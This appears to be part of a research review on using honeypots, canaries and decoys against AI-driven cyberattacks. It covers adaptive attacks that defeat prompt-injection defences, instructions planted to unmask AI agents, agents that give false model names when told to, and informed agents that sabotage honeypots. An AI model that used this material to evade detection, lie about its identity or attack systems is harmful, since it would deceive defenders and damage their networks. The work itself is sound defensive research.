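Companies increasingly have their own AI agents, which can trigger decoys because they read logs and search for passwords much as an attacker's agent does. The safer way to prevent this is to restrict each agent to the files it needs and keep decoys out of those files. The defender can also give the agents a private list of decoys to skip, but an intruder who steals the list will know where every decoy is.

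The worst error the Gingerbread House can make is sending a customer to the copy, where their order would disappear. Roh and colleagues ran an ordinary link-following program after 117 attacks, and the router never confirmed it as an attacker. But unlike real customers, the program did not log in, search or upload anything. On a site with 10,000 visitors a day, an error rate of 0.1% would send ten of them to the copy each day. An operator could first run the router for a few weeks without diverting anyone, then count how many known customers it would have confirmed as attackers.

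Training can fairly easily stop an agent from obeying planted text, because an attacker loses nothing by ignoring such instructions. An attacker loses more by avoiding honeytokens, since some of the passwords an agent finds are real and it usually has to try one to find out. The Gingerbread House can also detect the exploit itself, which an attacker cannot give up. In the valid runs, more than half of ARTEX's confirmations came from attack code sent to a predicted place, which did not require the agent to take any bait.

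## Testing against attackers who expect deception

In experiments so far, most attackers knew little about the decoys they faced. Real attackers can learn more by downloading the popular open-source honeypots, reading the research on them and practising on a private copy. A decoy that depends on being unfamiliar therefore works less well as it becomes popular.

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. For decoys, the equivalent of the key is the list of which machines, files and passwords are fake, so a fair test tells the attacker everything else about the defence.

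Research on protecting language models shows that an easier test can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model produce forbidden material). The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

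One of these defences, MELON, relies on a secret, much as a decoy does. It runs the model a second time on a hidden dummy task and checks whether the model still takes the same actions, which would suggest that an injected instruction caused them. An automated attack got past MELON 76% of the time without knowing about the dummy task, and 95% of the time with full details. These percentages don't carry over to honeypots, but testing honeypots only against uninformed attackers would also be a mistake.

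### Deceptions that survive being known

Suppose the defender picks three of ten identical-looking machines at random to be honeypots. An attacker who learns this policy still can't tell which machines to avoid. If the defender instead always makes the honeypots look like the oldest machines, an attacker who learns the policy can avoid all three.

The same difference runs through the deceptions in earlier sections. (A tell is a detail that gives a decoy away.)

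| Deception | What happens when the attacker learns how it works |
|---|---|
| Honeypots placed at random | The attacker knows the odds but not the locations |
| peSSE warnings | Ignoring the warnings still gains a rational attacker nothing |
| Disguises chosen for an attacker who knows the scheme | Nothing changes, because the calculation already assumed this |
| Disguises aimed at an attacker's fixed preference | The attacker avoids the bait and may find the valuable machines |
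| Standard honeypots with a published tell | The attacker recognises them until someone fixes the tell |
| Planted instructions for AI attackers | Developers train their models to ignore them |

A defender can also plan for decoys that the attacker sometimes recognises. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) describes a game in which real machines are normally busy and honeypots idle, but the defender can disguise either as the other. The attacker has a detector that catches 90% of disguised machines and wrongly flags 30% of undisguised ones, and both sides know these rates.

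When 28% of the machines are honeypots, the defender's best policy is to simulate activity on about half of the honeypots, leave the rest idle, and make about 9% of the real machines look idle. The attacker's best reply depends on both the activity and the detector. Any other reply almost always gives the defender a better result, so the defender benefits from the attacker's mistakes without having to predict them.

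A defender who also wants to exploit attackers' habits can place decoys at random throughout the network and add a few aimed at a bias. If attackers see through the extra decoys, the rest should still work, as long as the extras reveal nothing about the real machines.

### Agents that know the tells

Warning attackers about decoys can help the defender, but teaching them to recognise the decoys may not. In September 2026, Cordeiro and colleagues tested this with Rouxii, a penetration-testing program in which a language model selects what to examine and fixed code examines it.

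The researchers ran two versions of the experiment with the same models, tools and targets. In one version, the prompt also explained the signs that give away known honeypots and gave a rule for classifying them. The targets were a real remote-login server and three popular open-source honeypots. Cowrie imitates a login server, Conpot imitates industrial controllers and their web page, and GasPot imitates the gauges on fuel tanks. The researchers tested three open models on 11 combinations of these targets, 12 times each. The study produced 1,544 reports, including those from two other attack programs run for comparison.

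| Target | Called a honeypot, ordinary prompt | Called a honeypot, prompt with tells |
|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Conpot and GasPot | 91 of 864 (11%) | 838 of 864 (97%) |
| All honeypots | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |
| Real login server | 7 of 142 (5%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |

The overall rise from 19% to 97% does not show how much recognition rates differed between the honeypots. Agents with the ordinary prompt already recognised Cowrie about two thirds of the time, and one model recognised it every time. The 19% figure therefore understates the risk for a company that relies on a standard Cowrie installation.

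The agents saw almost the same evidence under both prompts, so Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that "framing, not evidence" limited the ordinary agents. "Knowledge" seems more accurate than "framing", because the second prompt explained what the evidence meant and how to classify it. The study is strong evidence that standard honeypots fail against an informed agent. But because that agent had guidance and the three honeypots were well known, the study provides little evidence about whether an agent could work out the signs of an unfamiliar decoy on its own.

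The study also included no commercial models and only one real service. The 142 checks for false alarms were repeated tests of the same kind of login server, and the study included no real industrial devices. An old but genuine fuel gauge might look odd enough for an informed agent to dismiss it as fake.

Informed agents also reacted more strongly to a warning. Cordeiro and colleagues asked each agent for its next move, then asked again after warning it that honeypots were present. Informed agents that had first chosen to attack switched to avoiding the target in 40% of cases, compared with 23% for agents without knowledge of the tells. These figures combine real services and honeypots, so they don't show how many real services the warning would have protected.

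An attacker who recognises a honeypot may sabotage it. The researchers gave the agents ways to do this, and the informed agents chose to in 655 of 663 opportunities. One attack stopped a honeypot from responding while a basic check still showed it as running. Another made a honeypot give out false information. Defenders should therefore test their honeypots by using them as an attacker would, and keep them updated. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet survey of 7,605 honeypots in which 27% had gone without an update for 31 months.

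### Spending a limited budget on real and fake machines

An attacker only needs to avoid wasting too much on honeypots, which doesn't require recognising every one. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an AI attacker up to $5 to spend on its language model, OpenAI's older o3-mini. The attacker faced 20 apparently vulnerable machines, of which 12 were real and eight were honeypots.

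1. The attacker inspects each machine from outside and drops those that look clearly fake. This removed half the honeypots and no real machines.
2. It ranks the others. A machine scores higher if it looks genuine and has a serious flaw, and lower if the attacker has already spent a lot on it. The penalty for past spending grows when the attacker is using up its budget too fast.
3. After breaking in, it checks again and leaves if the machine seems fake.

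Xie and colleagues compared this policy with choosing machines at random and with giving every machine an equal share of the budget. The table gives the average number of real machines the attacker broke into and confirmed, out of the four it was capable of breaking into.

| Budget | Random choice | Equal shares | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $3 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.33 |
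| $5 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.66 |

Each figure comes from only three runs. At $5, the full policy confirmed 11 real machines in total, compared with nine for equal shares, so the advantage could be chance.

Recognising honeypots from outside also contributed less than the paper's title might suggest. With a $5 budget, the full policy wasted 18 cents on honeypots, compared with 20 cents for random choice and 23 for equal shares. The attacker still confirmed 3.33 real machines without the outside inspection, but only 0.33 without the penalty for past spending, so knowing when to give up on an expensive machine mattered far more.

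The check after breaking in was more useful. Without it, the average fell to 2.66. It identified all eight honeypots and all eight real machines in a separate test, and cut the money spent on each honeypot by about 92%. But this accuracy depended on the test network, where real machines could connect to an outside server and honeypots could not. Many companies also block such connections from their real servers, so on their networks the attacker might abandon real machines it had broken into.

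In this model, a honeypot costs the attacker only money. Inside a company network, it would also raise an alert, possibly as soon as the attacker connected to inspect it. Rouxii's agents likewise had to connect to honeypots to recognise them. An informed attacker can therefore avoid being delayed or diverted by a honeypot and still trigger the alert.

### Deciding whether to attack

A simple calculation shows how recognition changes the value of decoys when being caught does cost something. Suppose a real machine is worth 10 points to the attacker, getting caught on a fake one loses 10, and every attack costs 1 point in time and money. If the attacker thinks a machine is fake with probability s, attacking it gains on average

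10(1 − s) − 10s − 1 = 9 − 20s

The attacker should attack when s is below 0.45 and skip the machine when it is higher.

Suppose that 30% of the machines are decoys, and that the attacker inspects each machine before deciding. The inspection recognises a share r of the decoys and never mistakes a real machine for a fake one. A machine that passes is still fake with probability

s = 0.3(1 − r) / (0.3(1 − r) + 0.7)

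The table uses Rouxii's two recognition rates.

| | 19% of decoys recognised | 97% of decoys recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a machine that passes is fake | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Average gain from attacking it | 3.8 points | 8.7 points |
| Chance of hitting a decoy in five such attacks | 77% | 6% |
| Share of decoys needed to deter the attacker | 50% | 96% |

Adding more decoys is a poor response to an attacker who recognises nearly all of them. A company with 70 real machines could deter the uninformed attacker with 71 decoys, but would need about 1,900 to deter the informed one.

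Better decoys help more, mainly by catching the attacker. If 30% of the machines are decoys and the attacker can't recognise any of them, s is 0.30, so the attacker still attacks but hits a decoy 30% of the time. Deterrence takes many decoys that are hard to recognise. If 60% of the machines are decoys, for instance, the attacker is deterred as long as they recognise fewer than about 45% of the decoys.

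An AI attacker is even harder to deter if its operator can easily start again. If the attacker loses 1 point instead of 10 when caught, it should attack whenever s is below 0.82.

The defender can also make real machines look fake. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019) describes this older idea, known as a fake honeypot, as a way to scare attackers off. Suppose the company has 70 real machines and 30 decoys, and gives 28 of the real ones the signs of a honeypot. The informed attacker sees 57 suspicious machines: the 28 disguised real ones and 29 recognised decoys. A suspicious machine is fake with probability 29/57, or 0.51, so attacking one loses 1.2 points on average, and the attacker should leave all 57 alone.

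The company could disguise up to 35 real machines this way before attacking a suspicious one became worthwhile. Against an attacker who recognises only 19% of decoys, the limit would be six, because fewer actual decoys would look suspicious to that attacker. An attacker's skill at spotting decoys can therefore help the defender.

The policy also works, within limits, when attackers know about it. The defender would naturally disguise the most valuable machines, and an attacker who expects this has more reason to try machines that look suspicious. If each disguised machine is worth 20 points, the company can disguise only 16. The other real machines look real and need other protection. To test the idea on AI attackers, researchers could add real servers with honeypot tells to the Rouxii experiment and count how many the informed agents skip.

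In *Deception by Design*, Pawlick and Zhu (2015) found a similar effect in a game where the defender can disguise both real machines and honeypots. An attacker who can't tell them apart gives up when honeypots make up more than about 40% of the network. Pawlick and Zhu then gave the attacker a detector that catches 80% of disguises but wrongly flags half of the undisguised machines.

With 50% honeypots, the detector lowered the defender's average result from 0.5 points to about −2, because the attacker, who would otherwise have stayed away altogether, now attacked some of the time. With 30 to 40% honeypots, the detector helped the defender, because the attacker sometimes held back instead of attacking everything.

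### Retesting as attackers learn

A test result goes out of date when attackers learn something new about the defence. The defender should repeat the test whenever someone publishes a way to spot the deception, a paper on it or the source code of a product in use. Rouxii makes repeating the test easy, because the tester can add the new information to the agent's prompt and leave everything else unchanged. Its ordinary version took about five minutes per run.

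Varying the decoys limits the damage each time attackers learn how to spot one. Suppose a company uses five equally common honeypot designs with unrelated tells, and an attacker learns to recognise one design 97% of the time. The attacker then recognises only about 19% of the company's honeypots. The designs must differ in more than their names, since five versions of the Cowrie honeypot could share a tell.

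*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker and a defender who repeatedly respond to each other's past behaviour. The paper proves that play settles on the best equilibrium for the defender if the defender keeps varying the share of honeypots slightly around its optimal value. The proof assumes that both sides learn by a particular rule, which real attackers may not follow.

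Some of the attackers in a test should keep what they learn from one attempt to the next. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested a jailbreak method that does this against two fixed defences. The method succeeded 98% of the time with no defence, and 97.9% and 93.4% of the time against the two defences. A decoy test can include this kind of attacker by letting an agent save notes after each run, then attack the same network again with the decoys in new places. If the agent's success rate keeps rising, it is learning to recognise the decoys themselves.

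Roh and colleagues only partly tested the Gingerbread House, which sends confirmed attackers to a copy of the application, against attackers who expect deception. They told their attackers to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but gave them no method for detecting deception. The attack tool ARTEX kept a database between runs, and in 22 of 176 runs it retrieved records from an earlier attack on the same flaw. This memory was a side effect of the set-up, and ARTEX was not using it to study the defence. The defence still clearly reduced compromises when the researchers left out the affected tasks. In seven runs, an attacker who had broken in could see the copy's internal names, which a learning attacker could use to recognise the copy next time.

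Testers should report the worst result as well as the average. Averaging Rouxii's two recognition rates would give 58%, which matches neither attacker's rate. A fixed set of attacks can also make a weak defence look strong. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several defences on one small model. On average, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8%. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones.

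Attackers can succeed through persistence as well as skill. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), paid red teamers tried to make the model GPT-5-Mini break its instructions. Their attempts worked 1.5% of the time, but they made about 33 attempts per task and succeeded in 36% of the tasks. Extra training of the model cut the success rate to 0.4% per attempt and 12% per task. A decoy test should likewise measure the attacker's chance of success after one attempt and after many, such as 10 or 100.

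Tests should also include human attackers. On a selection of the defences that Nasr and colleagues studied, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human red teamers succeeded in all of them. The comparison favoured the humans because a success by any one of them counted, but defenders also face many attackers.

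## Deploying deception and judging whether it works

Companies that plant decoys often repair real weaknesses at the same time. If break-ins then fall, they may credit the decoys for a drop that the repairs caused. Most experiments on deception compare a network with decoys to one without, and leave the same weaknesses open in both, so they don't show whether repairs alone would have worked as well.

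### Decoys compared with repairs

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, made this comparison with AI attackers. The target was a small web service that released its records to anyone with the right key, and a forgotten debugging page displayed that key. A small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters attacked each of three versions of the service 20 times.

| Version | What the debugging page returned | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
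|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Repaired | An error message | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Repaired, with a canary | A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from the repair. The canary added detection, and the service automatically blocked any client that used the fake key. In the one remaining session, the model tried a different, invalid key and then ran out of turns.

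However, this experiment could not have shown that the canary prevented anything, because the repair alone had already cut thefts to zero. Real networks also have weaknesses their owners haven't found, so a better test would leave a second, less obvious weakness in both repaired versions and count how often the block stopped the attacker from reaching it. The sample was also small, so even with no thefts in 20 attacks, the true theft rate could be as high as about 16%.

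Ghifiardi told the model where to find the debugging page, so the 19 detections don't show how often an attacker would find the bait unaided. In an earlier trial, the decoys for a larger model were in other places, including a backup file with a fake key, while the debugging page still leaked the real one. In both sessions with decoys, the model took the records in six requests and never touched a decoy. Two sessions are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that defenders who repair a leak should put a canary in the same place, which takes little effort.

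### Cutting off the attacker

In a separate test on Google Cloud, Ghifiardi gave the attacking client a valid key, so only detection could stop it. The client logged in to a honeypot, and the service refused its next request for records within 303 milliseconds of the start of that login. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests after the block.

That is fast enough to act on even a short warning, and Tracebit's canaries gave a median warning of eight minutes. But the attacker was a fixed script, and the 303 milliseconds came from a single run. The test shows that an alert can trigger a block almost at once, but it doesn't show that the block would stop an agent that looks for another way in.

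A team of agents is harder to stop. In another trial, three of five attacking agents used the fake key and lost access 39 to 59 seconds after the service showed it to them, but the other two could continue. No agent stole any records, but this doesn't show that the blocks prevented theft, because all 90 attempts went to an address that did not exist. Against such a team, the defender would also have to revoke whatever the agents share, such as a stolen account.

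### Identifying what touched the decoy

An alert alone doesn't show whether a script, an AI agent or a person triggered it. The difference affects the response, since blocking may be enough to stop a script, but an agent may try another route within seconds.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a public honeypot run by Palisade Research that uses two tests to distinguish AI agents from ordinary scripts and people. The first is an instruction planted in the honeypot's messages, such as a request to run a command containing the name of the first US president, which ordinary scripts can't understand. The second is reply time. People understand the request but need several seconds to read it and type a reply, whereas the AI agents that the researchers tested typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

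In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight passed the first test. By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard listed 16.6 million attempts, 14 potential AI agents and three that had passed both tests. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report the same two counts for early 2026, after more than 21 million attempts. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

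These figures are a poor guide to how common AI attackers are now. They predate the spread of ARTEX, and an exposed login server mostly attracts mass scanning rather than targeted attacks. The honeypot also misses any agent that ignores the planted instruction. An agent that reasons for a long time or waits for a person's approval can follow the instruction but respond slowly enough to look human in the second test.

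Pasquini and colleagues found that planted instructions can also expose the honeypot. They used a published injection to ask five models for their names, and none gave its own name in 30 runs. In the runs they could assess, every agent recognised the injection during the attack, and 12 of 21 later called the machine a honeypot or trap.

Their own decoys require a visitor to write a change record before receiving passwords, and ask for the model's name as a routine part of connecting. In the same comparison, this produced the right name in 14 of 15 runs. Agents often try the names of retired models first, so the researchers reject common false names and accept the first valid name that isn't one of them. This rule raised accuracy from 76% to 89% across three decoys. If an agent gives no usable name, a program compares its writing with samples from known models.

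| Evidence used | Correct model out of 15, on two decoys |
|---|---|
| Name given by the agent | 88% and 90% |
| Writing style | 45% and 54% |
| Name, or style if no usable name | 91% and 92% |

Writing style is useful for identifying agents mainly when they lie about which model they are. Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, and the models did so in 92% of runs. Accuracy based on the name fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy based on style fell only from 81% to 77%. These style figures are higher than those in the table, probably because this test used fewer models and a single task, and the program already had samples of every model doing that task.

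The researchers suggest trusting the model name an agent gives only if the defender has writing samples from that model. This rule raised accuracy against the lying agents from 8% to 79%, but all three false names belonged to models for which the researchers had no samples. An attacker could get around the rule by claiming to be a popular model for which the defender does have samples.

Another decoy identifies the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. It leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the harness times out. It also leaks three fake credentials in different formats, because some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it. From these and similar clues, the decoy correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs, though an attacker could change some of the settings that produce these clues.

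A defender who knows the model and harness can test the company's decoys against the same combination. In a small live deployment, the decoys identified one attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in the original tests. Identifying the software doesn't reveal who sent the agent, since many groups can use it.

### Fixed decoys or language-model honeypots

A honeypot with prepared replies is cheap and fast, but an attacker soon enters a command that has no prepared reply. Using a real machine avoids this problem, but an intruder who controls it may use it to attack others. A honeypot run by a language model can make up a reply to any command without giving the intruder a real machine.

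*SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of honeypots run by language models, found limits that more convincing text cannot remove. If an intruder orders the honeypot to download a program from the intruder's own server, the model can report success, but the intruder will see that nothing connected to the server. Language models also struggle with screens that update continuously, and they can't run an uploaded program. The reviewers therefore doubt that these honeypots will fool skilled human attackers.

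Honeypots seldom need such realism for scripted attacks. In one deployment covered by the review, 99.2% of the activity was simple scanning. The remaining sessions averaged 5.83 commands on the honeypot with the best language model and 2.96 on Cowrie, an ordinary honeypot. Bridges and colleagues conclude that AI agents are the best target for language-model honeypots.

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model honeypots against four AI attackers. Five inexpensive models imitated 16 web applications, which the attackers tried to break into. The attackers knew they might face a honeypot and could leave if they recognised one. They sent an average of 78.5 requests to the language-model honeypots and 30.7 to honeypots with fixed replies, which they usually recognised.

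Extra instructions to the honeypot had mixed results:

| Instructions to the honeypot's model | Requests per attack | Recognised as a honeypot | Ordinary function tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the application | 78.5 | 24% | 84% |
| Also convince attackers that it is secure | 101.9 | 45% | 84% |
| Also plant instructions for AI attackers | 49.1 | 50% | 62% |

The last version failed more of the ordinary tests because it planted instructions even in replies to harmless requests.

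More requests do not always mean a better honeypot. In one variation, Vero and colleagues left out the earlier conversation whenever it seemed irrelevant to the next reply. Requests from one attacker rose from 83 to 110, but the share of function tests passed fell from 97% to 61%, and the attacker recognised the honeypot 66% of the time, up from 38%. Some of the extra requests may have been attempts to make sense of contradictory replies. A defender who wants intelligence should count the new techniques and targets an attacker reveals rather than requests.

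Delay is another weakness. The median reply took between 3.3 and 13.7 seconds, depending on the model, and attackers repeatedly cited slow responses as evidence of a honeypot. A faster model that reused stored replies cut the delay to 0.2 seconds. However, the attacker recognised this version 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the same model without stored replies. (That attacker also often mistook real applications for honeypots.)

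On average, the attackers' models cost about 3.5 times as much to run as the honeypots' models. The defender's advantage disappears when the attacker's model is cheap enough. It can also reverse if a script floods the honeypot with requests, because the defender pays for every reply. Bridges and colleagues call this a denial-of-wallet attack, and describe a deployment in which normal attack traffic would have exceeded the model provider's limits. They recommend a filter that answers scans and common commands with stored replies and passes only the rest to the model.

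An attacker can also try to manipulate the honeypot's model, for example by sending a command that contains a hidden instruction to reveal the model's prompt. If this works, the attacker learns that the machine is fake. The honeypots in Honeyval had no access to real systems, which limits the damage, and a spending cap would limit the bill for running the model. An isolated copy of the real application, as in the Gingerbread House, avoids made-up replies but takes more work to build and maintain.

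A company that mainly wants an alarm is better off with a few fixed canaries than with a language-model honeypot. The honeypot makes more sense for a defender who wants to keep AI attackers busy or study them, and who has someone to read the results.

### How many attacks the canaries will catch

Suppose a company plants eight canaries, and an intruder has a 30% chance of touching each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one alert is

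1 − 0.7^8 ≈ 94%

The eight canaries are not independent, because one intruder's habits affect all of them. An intruder who searches every folder for passwords may touch most of the canaries, while one who already has the right password may touch none.

Suppose half of intruders search widely and have a 50% chance of touching each canary, while the other half go straight to their target and have a 10% chance. The average is still 30%, but the probability of an alert is now

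½ × (1 − 0.5^8) + ½ × (1 − 0.9^8) ≈ 78%

The company would miss about 22% of intrusions instead of 6%. In the extreme case, 30% of intruders touch every canary and the rest touch none, so eight canaries catch no more intruders than one.

The company should therefore place its canaries on different routes, including the most direct one to its valuable data, as well as varying their design. It can check coverage by running test attacks and counting those that raise no alert. Multiplying the results for individual canaries would repeat the mistake in the first calculation.

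### What false alarms do to an alert

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect honeypots to produce "near-zero false positives". But even a few false alarms matter, because real intrusions are rare. Suppose the company suffers one intrusion a year and its canaries have a 78% chance of catching it. In the table, each intrusion counts as one alert, and each row adds a new source of false alarms.

| Sources of false alarms | False alarms a year | Chance that an alert is real |
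|---|---|---|
| An employee opens a canary file once a year | 1 | 44% |
| An inventory scan also touches a canary every month | 13 | 6% |
| A company AI agent also tries a fake password every week | 65 | 1% |

The company can easily exclude the inventory scan because it runs at known times from a known machine. The AI agent is harder to deal with. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page, used the fake key it found there and lost access.

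Waiting for several alerts before responding may not help, since an agent that searches every folder can touch all eight canaries in a minute. Ghifiardi recommends treating use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence, and keeping the response limited and easy to reverse. The blocks in these trials lasted 15 minutes and applied to one client.

An alert triggered by the company's own agent can still be useful. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys outside the area each agent has permission to work in. An agent that touches one may be under an intruder's control or may have exceeded its instructions. The company would want to know in either case, but should record these alerts separately from intrusions.

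### Public trials and proposals

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, already advises companies to add decoys to zero-trust access, in which a network checks each user and device before granting access to a resource (Fadilpašić, 2026, *CISA urges business to deploy decoys, lures, and honeypots to catch hackers*).

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has run trials of cyber deception. *NCSC collects evidence on cyber deception* (Say, 2024) reports that it first asked organisations that already used deception to share evidence, with the aim of encouraging wider use. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* describes a pilot with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers. The NCSC found that useful measures of results were hard to produce, suppliers used inconsistent terms and impartial advice was scarce. It also warned that badly configured tools could miss attacks,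 create false confidence or give intruders a way in.

ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* calls the trial results positive so far. However, the five published lessons are mostly about how organisations choose and run the tools, and they include no figures for attacks detected or prevented. This makes them more useful for buying deception tools than for judging whether deception works.

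About 90% of the organisations preferred to keep their use of deception secret. The NCSC points to evidence that attackers become less confident when they know a company has honeypots. This fits the Tularosa study's results for warned attackers who faced decoys.

The NCSC planned to deploy at least 5,000 decoy systems on the UK internet, 20,000 inside organisations' networks and 200,000 in cloud environments, along with two million honeytokens. Even if only one honeytoken in 100 caused a false alarm each year, the programme would have to deal with about 55 false alarms a day.

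Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose honeypots designed for AI agents. They want governments and philanthropists to fund public research, and existing honeypot operators to start recording agent activity. Amazon's MadPot network, for instance, already has tens of thousands of sensors. Decoys with defences of varying difficulty could show how real attackers' abilities change over time. A new international exchange would combine warnings from AI companies, cloud providers and other organisations.

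Palisade found that a single honeypot detects very few AI agents, so combining data from several would help. Sharing the decoys themselves is riskier, because attackers soon learn about a widely used design. Pasquini and colleagues call deception "a depreciating asset" and use AI agents to design and test new decoys. Members of an exchange could share what attackers did while keeping their decoys different.

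### Measures to report

Bridges and colleagues group honeypot measures into believability, accuracy of imitation, cost to the attacker (including the intelligence gained) and cost to the defender. They treat the last two as the main signs of success, and use the others to explain why a honeypot fails to hold attackers. For a whole deployment, the most useful figures to report are:

- **Harm prevented:** the share of attackers who reach real data with repairs alone, and with repairs plus decoys.
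- **Missed attacks:** the share of attacks that trigger no decoy at all.
- **Usable warning:** the share of attacks in which the defender responds before serious damage occurs.
- **False alarms:** the number per month from staff and from the company's AI agents, and the work that automatic blocks interrupt.
- **Results by attacker:** separate figures for people, AI agents and scripts, and for attackers who know how the decoys work.
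- **Total cost:** the price of the decoys, plus the hours that staff spend updating them and investigating alerts.
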